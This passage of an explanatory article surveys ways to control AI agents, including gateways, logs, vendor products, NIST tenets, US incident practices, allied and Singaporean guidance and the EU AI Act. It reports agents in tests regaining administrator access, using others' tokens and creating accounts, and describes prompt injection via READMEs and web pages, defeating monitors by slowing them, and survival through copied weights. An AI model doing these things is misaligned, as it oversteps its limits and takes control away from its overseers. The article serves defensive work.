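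Microsoft is also testing agent protection in the version of Defender that runs on employees' computers. pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* describes a coding assistant that reads a project's README file and finds a hidden instruction to ignore its previous ones. Classic security software looks for suspicious files and programs, so it may miss a trusted assistant that misuses its own access.

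A company may not need a new product to control agents at the network. Meghan Hollis of Gartner told IT Brew that firewall rules and separate network segments can isolate an agent, and that "we've been doing this for decades". Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix lets his agents contact only specific ports on specific machines.

### In the system that receives the request

The mail service can refuse the report email even if the agent has bypassed every earlier control. It receives no information about the customer records the agent has read, but it can restrict the agent's account to three recipients. A database can similarly cap how many rows one account reads in an hour. Companies usually set such limits in software they already have, and if another firm runs that software, they can set only the limits that firm offers.

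The receiving system's log is also valuable evidence. Oswal and Cadeddu note that most logs come from the party whose behaviour they record, which is adequate for debugging but not for a dispute. Their own system signs each entry, links it to the ones before it, and lets the customer verify an exported copy with a separate tool. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could still rewrite the history, and only somebody with an earlier export could prove it. An outside mail provider's log doesn't have this weakness, because the agent's operator can't access it.

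Comparing the two logs can reveal actions that bypassed the gateway. If the gateway recorded 12 emails from the report agent and the mail service recorded 14, two took another route. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend a similar way to find unregistered agents, which is to look for those that appear in one source but not another. Comparing the logs works only if the agent has its own account. If it uses the finance manager's login, its emails and hers look the same in the mail service's log.

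### What the sellers claim

Akeyless gives two arguments for its slogan, "runtime enforcement, not another IdP" (identity provider). An agent may run for less than a second and finish before a directory has registered it. A directory entry also can't intercept a destructive query once the agent has its token.

McDaniel, whose company sells tools for finding leaked keys, prioritises credentials. At a security conference in August 2026 he said "nothing that's not human should have a password", as SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports. Ben Hanson of Zenity, an agent security company, argued the same week that restricting privileges is too simple and that companies also need to govern an agent's intent, behaviour and context.

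Each of these positions suits the company that holds it. Help Net Security lists Akeyless's other products as tools for secrets, certificates, passwords and privileged accounts, and none of them is an employee directory. Ping sells identity management and presents runtime checks as a natural evolution of it. Thiemann also observes that identity companies are extending the products their customers already own. A buyer shouldn't treat these companies' arguments as neutral advice, though they may still be right.

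Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar, two widely used policy engines, can evaluate a request whenever another program submits one. Nvidia's proxy uses OPA to check outgoing requests, Arcjet uses it to check tool calls, and Oswal and Cadeddu run Cedar before every action. Akeyless therefore overstates its case when it groups both engines with older technologies designed for predictable systems and says that most authorisation systems check permissions only at login or when they issue a token. The engines' usefulness depends on where a company puts the program that submits requests and how much information that program supplies.

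The products also differ less than their slogans do. Akeyless's gateway relies on temporary credentials, and Ping and Saviynt recommend them alongside their runtime checks. *AI agent security goes beyond access* (Wilson, 2026), which covers Okta's annual conference, lists visibility, limited permissions and a way to deal with actions agents have already taken. Even McDaniel wants systems to ask an agent what it is trying to do. Vendors now mostly agree that agents need both kinds of control, so a buyer would do better to ask how an agent could get around a particular product.

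### What a check on every action costs

Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the delay their design adds. Before each action, the agent must wait for a network round trip, a policy decision and a permanent log entry. They give no timings. If each check took 50 milliseconds and the report agent made 200 tool calls, the checks would add ten seconds, which hardly matters for a quarterly report.

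The signed log can cause a worse delay when many agents are at work. Each entry depends on the one before, so the system can add only one at a time. If each entry takes 20 milliseconds, the system can add 50 a second. A thousand agents that each act once every ten seconds need 100 a second, so the queue would keep growing. The system can instead let the agent proceed once the entry is saved, and sign the entry shortly afterwards. Until the entry is signed, someone could alter it without leaving a trace, so Oswal and Cadeddu treat the change as a security decision, not just a way to save time.

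Oswal and Cadeddu's design also needs a sidecar for each workload, a small helper program that obtains and renews the agent's identity. Every agent requires an extra container, shared storage, a registration entry and a change to how the company deploys it. They call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. A governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one. Most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes far less work than the first, but a company with only two agents benefits little from this reuse.

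When the controller is unreachable, the system refuses everything, including legitimate work. Using several controls makes such outages more frequent. If an email must pass five of them, each available 99.9% of the time and each failing independently, all five are working only 99.5% of the time:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The email would then be impossible to send for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single control.

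Copilot Studio gives an outside monitor one second to answer, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. If the monitor doesn't answer in time, the company's settings determine whether the call is allowed or blocked. Allowing it keeps agents working, but lets an attacker get past the monitor by slowing it down. Nvidia's supervisor keeps using the last valid rules if it can't fetch new ones. That seems a sensible compromise for short outages, although a permission the company withdraws during the outage stays in force until the connection returns.

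### What the controller learns, and who owns it

A controller can't judge the report email without information about it. A rule about recipients requires the addresses, and a rule about customer data may require the attachment. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that refusing unlisted actions by default doesn't limit this disclosure. If an administrator lets the controller read one more field, no action fails, so nothing alerts anyone that more data is leaving the agent.

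The controller may also receive data it doesn't use. Copilot Studio sends the user's prompt and recent conversation to the outside monitor with each proposed tool call. CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and inputs, but its service still receives the rest. A company that designs its own check could send the recipients and a sensitivity label instead of the whole attachment, but the check would then depend on the label being right.

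The cost of depending on one supplier is harder to estimate. Microsoft requires Entra and Agent 365 licences for each user, and Conditional Access protects only resources that use Entra. Sentry needs Nvidia's hardware. Replacing a gateway that holds all the credentials, rules and logs could mean reconnecting every agent and tool.

Open interfaces reduce the problem somewhat. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, notes that any security company can connect to Copilot Studio because its interface is open. OpenShell's code is also open, and Nvidia says developers can extend it to Arm and Intel machines. Customers might be able to reuse rules written for OPA in another product, but they would need to change them wherever the two products describe an action differently.

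### Agents that a supplier hosts

Many companies use agents that run on a supplier's servers, where the customer can't install its own sandbox or add a check to the code. The customer sees only the requests that reach its own systems and whatever the supplier chooses to share. Suppose a hosted version of the report agent reads a hidden instruction on a competitor's web page and then downloads the customer list. The customer's database log would show the download but not the page that caused it.

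Suppliers are beginning to give customers more records and control. Arcjet can collect records of Claude's activity through Anthropic's Compliance API, according to Help Net Security, which helps a customer reconstruct what happened. Copilot Studio goes further and lets an outside monitor block a tool call, but the monitor can't remove customer names from a call and let the rest through. CrowdStrike also doesn't scan what tools return, such as web pages and emails, which are common places for injected instructions. Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Anthropic are working to connect cloud-managed agents to OpenShell, which might eventually give customers a sandbox they control.

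Until then, the customer's firmest controls are on its own side. It can give the hosted agent a narrow credential, put a gateway in front of its own systems and keep those systems' logs long enough to investigate. It can also ask for a contract term giving it the supplier's records of every tool call, though the supplier would be an interested party in any dispute.

### Independent tests

No independent test of these commercial products appears to be public. The available evidence is mainly product documentation, announcements and statements from executives. Oswal and Cadeddu say that their paper is not an evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that more than 100 organisations are working with Nvidia's platform, but this doesn't show how well the platform stops an agent.

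Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, said the company's safety platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if AI companies had used it in their evaluations, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. This is plausible, but it depends on the rules in place. The agents needed the shared package service, so any workable policy would have allowed them to reach it. A rule that permitted downloads and blocked uploads might have prevented the message board, but it would have done less about a flaw in the package service itself, which had its own connection to the internet. OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a set of rules stays within limits the operator has defined. It wouldn't show whether the platform could have stopped the breach, because it examines only the rules and not the package service.

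A buyer can run a small test before signing a contract. The security team forbids the agent from emailing a test address, then tries to make it do so through the approved mail tool, a script, a second credential and a public sharing link. The team repeats these attempts with the controller disconnected. The test mailbox shows what got through, regardless of what the product recorded. Running the product during a week of ordinary work would show how many legitimate actions it refuses and how much time it adds.

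## What governments and standards bodies ask for

Governments have mostly given companies advice about AI agents, and very little of it is binding. The US has two main lines of work, both involving NIST. NIST's identity project applies identity standards to the agents companies use in their own business. The incident practices, which NIST wrote with two security agencies, cover agents that break out of their controls while a developer is training or testing them. The identity project starts from credentials, while the incident practices put more weight on containment, monitoring and shutdown.

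The US government changed its vocabulary for AI during 2026, so the names in these documents can be confusing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in communications and non-statutory documents. "SI agent" therefore just means "AI agent" and doesn't imply that the agent surpasses people. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The web page for NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project uses the new term, but the concept paper it links to still has "AI" in its title.

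### NIST's identity project

The February 2026 concept paper was a request for comments, open until 2 April. Booth and colleagues proposed to demonstrate existing standards on agents that do office work, analyse security data or develop software. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, they were considering SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across many systems and could help a company retire an agent from all of them at once. They were also considering Next Generation Access Control, a NIST-backed standard that lets events trigger policy changes.

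Several of their questions go well beyond issuing credentials. They ask whether an agent's permissions can change with its context, and how to track where its data came from. They also ask how sensitive data becomes once an agent has combined it from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. The quarterly report raises the same question, and a company could hardly answer it without recording what the agent has read.

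The project initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it offers little to organisations like Hugging Face or Services Australia, which had to deal with somebody else's agent.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, and NIST used them to write ten design tenets. It published these on 27 October 2026 in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They cover consumer agents as well as company ones. In Biometric Update's summary, they come down to these demands:

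- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- A person takes part when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails influence what the model chooses to do, but a model that refuses 99 out of 100 injected instructions still follows one, and an attacker can keep trying until that happens. NIST therefore wants fixed rules to determine access, so that a persuasive web page can't change the outcome. Guardrails still reduce the number of bad requests that reach those rules. According to the Technology Policy Institute, respondents to CAISI's separate request for information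 agreed most about the threat of injection through material an agent reads.

The tenets are supposed to work in combination. Biometric Update gives the example of a "confused deputy" attack, in which somebody without authority tricks a program that has it. Suppose a competitor's web page tells the report agent to email the customer list to a stranger. Stopping this takes four of the tenets' ideas:

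| Idea | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Delegation | Shows that the agent is acting for the finance manager, and within what limits |
| Least privilege | May keep the customer list away from the agent altogether |
| Policy separation | Keeps the rule about recipients outside the prompt, where the web page can't affect it |
| Deterministic decisions | Refuse the stranger's address every time, whatever reason the agent gives |

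With delegation alone, the company would have an excellent record of an email that should never have gone out.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to hold demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products. The guide should show buyers how to connect these products, but it won't show how much harm the systems prevent unless NIST also attacks them. Both the tenets and the guide are voluntary.

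### Practices for agents that escape their controls

The National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary incident practices on 16 October 2026. The NSA lists them as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies using finished agents can also apply them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

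The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

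The definition depends mostly on the word "uninstructed". An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, and the agencies treat a prompt injection as an instruction. If the report agent sends out the customer list because of a hidden message, that is an ordinary security incident, but it is a control incident if the agent sends the list because it thinks the recipients would find it useful. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal breach probably qualify as control incidents, but the Drift theft doesn't, because people carried it out.

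The distinction is useful once investigators know what happened, because the remedies differ. A company can block the source of an injection, but an agent that misbehaves without an injection may need retraining or a different task. In the first hour, though, responders often won't know which kind of incident they have. They have to stop the agent first, and they need a record of what it read to work out afterwards which kind it was.

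Six national agencies published guidance in May 2026 and Singapore published a framework in January, both described below, so National Law Review is wrong to call the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a narrower, more defensible claim that the document is the most detailed federal guidance on securing test environments.

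**Preparation.** The agencies tell operators to design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. An agent should have only the access its task requires and, where possible, run on infrastructure that the operator discards after one use. Its network traffic should go through a monitored gateway and reach only listed destinations. Operators should also look for ways an agent could survive a shutdown, especially by copying the model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Single-use machines might have helped OpenAI in July, when agents regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind.

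**Detection.** Operators should define each agent's intended actions and boundaries, and test their monitors by having people and AI systems try to defeat them. The agencies suggest planting canaries, items with no legitimate use, such as a fake password in a folder the agent shouldn't open. A canary should raise far fewer false alarms than the monitors described earlier, because ordinary work almost never touches it. But it catches only agents that come across it, and a capable agent might recognise it as a trap.

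**Shutdown.** The agencies ask for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. Copilot Studio, by contrast, lets customers choose to keep an agent running when its monitor doesn't respond. The stricter approach suits a test, because halting one wastes time and computing power but doesn't keep a customer waiting. Operators should also preserve the weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires, so they need a way to stop an agent without erasing the evidence.

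Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should allow the restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. At OpenAI, a restart check would have needed to attack the rebuilt package service, not just confirm that it was running.

Operators should meet their existing legal reporting duties and share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public "as early as feasible". That phrase sets no deadline, so a company that spent a month checking the facts could claim to have complied.

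### Do the incident practices neglect identity?

TechRadar's opinion piece on the victims of rogue agents argues that Practice 3.2 covers monitoring of the model, the harness (the software that runs the model), the host machine and the network, but omits the identity layer, which consists of logins, tokens, accounts and changes to permissions. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument should be judged on its merits. An organisation that an outside agent has broken into can see which credentials the agent presented and what those credentials gave it access to, but not the agent's model or harness.

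The complaint is too broad if it refers to the whole document. The first practice includes least privilege, and ExecutiveGov reports that the document refers to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens. The Russian technology site iXBT also lists revoking credentials among the steps for responding to an incident, in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). So the agencies do address what access operators should grant and withdraw, and the gap is in what operators should monitor.

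The best reply is that the practices weren't written primarily for organizations such as a bank whose agents work across dozens of outside services. Such a bank depends much more on identity records than a developer running a test does. The developer controls the model, the harness, the machine and the network, so it can observe the agent directly and should give it few credentials.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the agents in OpenAI's tests did not stay within the credentials they started with. They used other people's tokens and created administrator accounts. Identity logs are good at showing new accounts like these, so developers would gain something from adding identity to the list, probably with little extra effort.

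A NIST workshop in May 2026 gave some support to both credential controls and runtime monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop's 400 or more participants discussed stronger governance of agents' accounts, credentials and permissions. They also wanted containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent connected to many services. But the workshop found that monitoring identities, networks and machines may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour, so one of its technical priorities was to record activity in the agent's reasoning.

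NIST plans to build on the workshop by revising SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a second part might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST may also update its guidance on managing logs. These documents would reach ordinary companies, so they seem a better place than the October practices for guidance on monitoring agents' identities.

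### *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance under this title. It is for organisations that use agents, so it applies more directly to the company with the report agent than the October practices do.

The agencies emphasise credentials. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes them as saying that organisations should "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". They also want each agent to have a verified identity instead of static, long-lived credentials. One of their scenarios shows why monitoring can't fully make up for excessive permissions. Someone tricks an over-privileged agent into acting under its trusted identity, and detection is delayed because the logs look legitimate.

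But they don't treat the initial grant as enough. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, published by the authorisation company Permit.io, describes another of their scenarios, in which a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker then exploits permissions that should have lapsed and moves on to other agents' functions. The guidance also covers isolating a misbehaving agent and revoking its access.

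Permit.io and Zuplo interpret the same document differently, each emphasising the kind of control its own product provides. Permit.io concludes that continuous authorisation is the decisive control, while Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, places control at the boundary between the agent and its tools. Both interpretations are easy to reach because the agencies recommend several controls together.

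Zuplo also cites a survey by Kiteworks, another security vendor, in which 63% of organisations couldn't restrict agents to their stated purpose and 60% couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving one. Vendor figures need caution, and "quickly" could mean anything from seconds to hours. If the survey is roughly right, most organisations would fail to meet the guidance on shutdown today.

The guidance isn't binding on most organisations, and neither is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Contracts can still require organisations to follow such documents. A customer may insist on the controls during a security review, or an auditor checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 may ask it to show which agent did what and for whom. The NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities.

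### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users take responsibility.

Under the framework, an organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent, a decision that most identity guidance assumes has already been made. If the task is suitable, the organisation limits the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then sets checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The technical controls include testing before release and restricting the agent to approved services. For the quarterly report, a company following this advice might let the agent prepare the figures but require a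 person to approve the external email.

The authority also recognises that people may trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. The approval experiments described earlier support this, since reviewers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. A checkpoint therefore needs its own test, such as planting a bad request to see whether the reviewer refuses it.

### The EU AI Act

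The EU AI Act is law, but its most relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems and haven't started. Most were originally due to start in August 2026, the date many guides still give. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as certain machines.

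Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The quarterly report agent almost certainly isn't, however much customer data it can read, but other laws, including EU data protection law, still apply to it.

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. Providers have to build the system to log events automatically over its lifetime. They also have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The stop has to halt the system "in a safe state", which could be difficult if an agent is halfway through a change, as in the earlier ledger example.

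Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under that rule, a log from 18 June, the day of the Medicare breach, would have been kept until at least 18 December, well after the Australian government learned of the breach in September.

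The EU AI Act has a general cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems but no specific rule on token lifetimes, separate agent identities or checks before each tool call. A provider could use such controls to meet the general requirement. Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to support the Act, may eventually add some detail.

### How the documents compare

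| | Before the agent starts | While it works | When something goes wrong | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's design tenets | A separate identity; minimal, temporary access | Fixed access decisions; a tamper-evident record; a person when stakes rise | Revoke access | No |
| October incident practices | Least privilege; listed network destinations; leaders' approval | Canaries and tested monitors | Shut down, keep evidence, test controls before restarting | No |
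| Six-agency guidance | A verified identity; access limited by resource, operation and time | Permission checks that continue after startup | Isolate the agent and revoke access | No |
| Singapore's framework | A suitable task; limits on autonomy, tools and data | Human approval at checkpoints; approved services only | People remain accountable | No |
| EU AI Act | Logging and a means of stopping the system, built in by the provider | Trained overseers; monitoring by the deployer | Suspend use and notify | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

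The one binding law in the table, the EU AI Act, covers human oversight and logs most fully, whereas the voluntary documents focus more on credentials. This is partly because the EU wrote the Act for AI systems in general, many of which only produce a score or recommendation for a person to consider. An agent that acts every few seconds leaves its overseer much less time to review each action, so even the trained overseer the Act requires may approve requests by reflex.

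None of the documents settles which control should come first. The tenets and the six-agency guidance lean towards narrow access, but both also call for decisions or checks while the agent is working. The October practices also begin with least privilege, but the rest are written on the assumption that it will fail.

### Earlier research proposals

Researchers proposed many of these ideas before agents were in wide use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, describes three measures: agent identifiers, so that other parties would know they were dealing with an agent and which one; real-time monitoring to flag problems; and activity logs that investigators could use to reconstruct them later. The paper also considers agents that people run on their own computers, where no central company sees the activity, and suggests that providers of computing power or online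 tools could carry out some of these measures. It warns that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the records.

Chan and other colleagues developed the identifier further in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposing to attach it to a single instance of a system, such as one conversation, and link it to information that others might need. One of their reasons was that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In the Medicare case, if the agent had carried an identifier and Services Australia had checked for it, the agency could have contacted OpenAI in June instead of waiting for an email in September.

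*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro, Chan and colleagues, addresses whose authority an agent is using. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard, with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A service can check all three before it accepts a request. The subject and actor fields in the report agent's tokens follow the same logic. South later became lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents as part of a project covering both existing standards and longer-term problems.

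These proposals work best when agents cooperate. The Medicare portal required no login, so there was no reason for it to require a token, and an agent could visit without identifying itself. A public website could block or slow down unidentified visitors, but this would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous.
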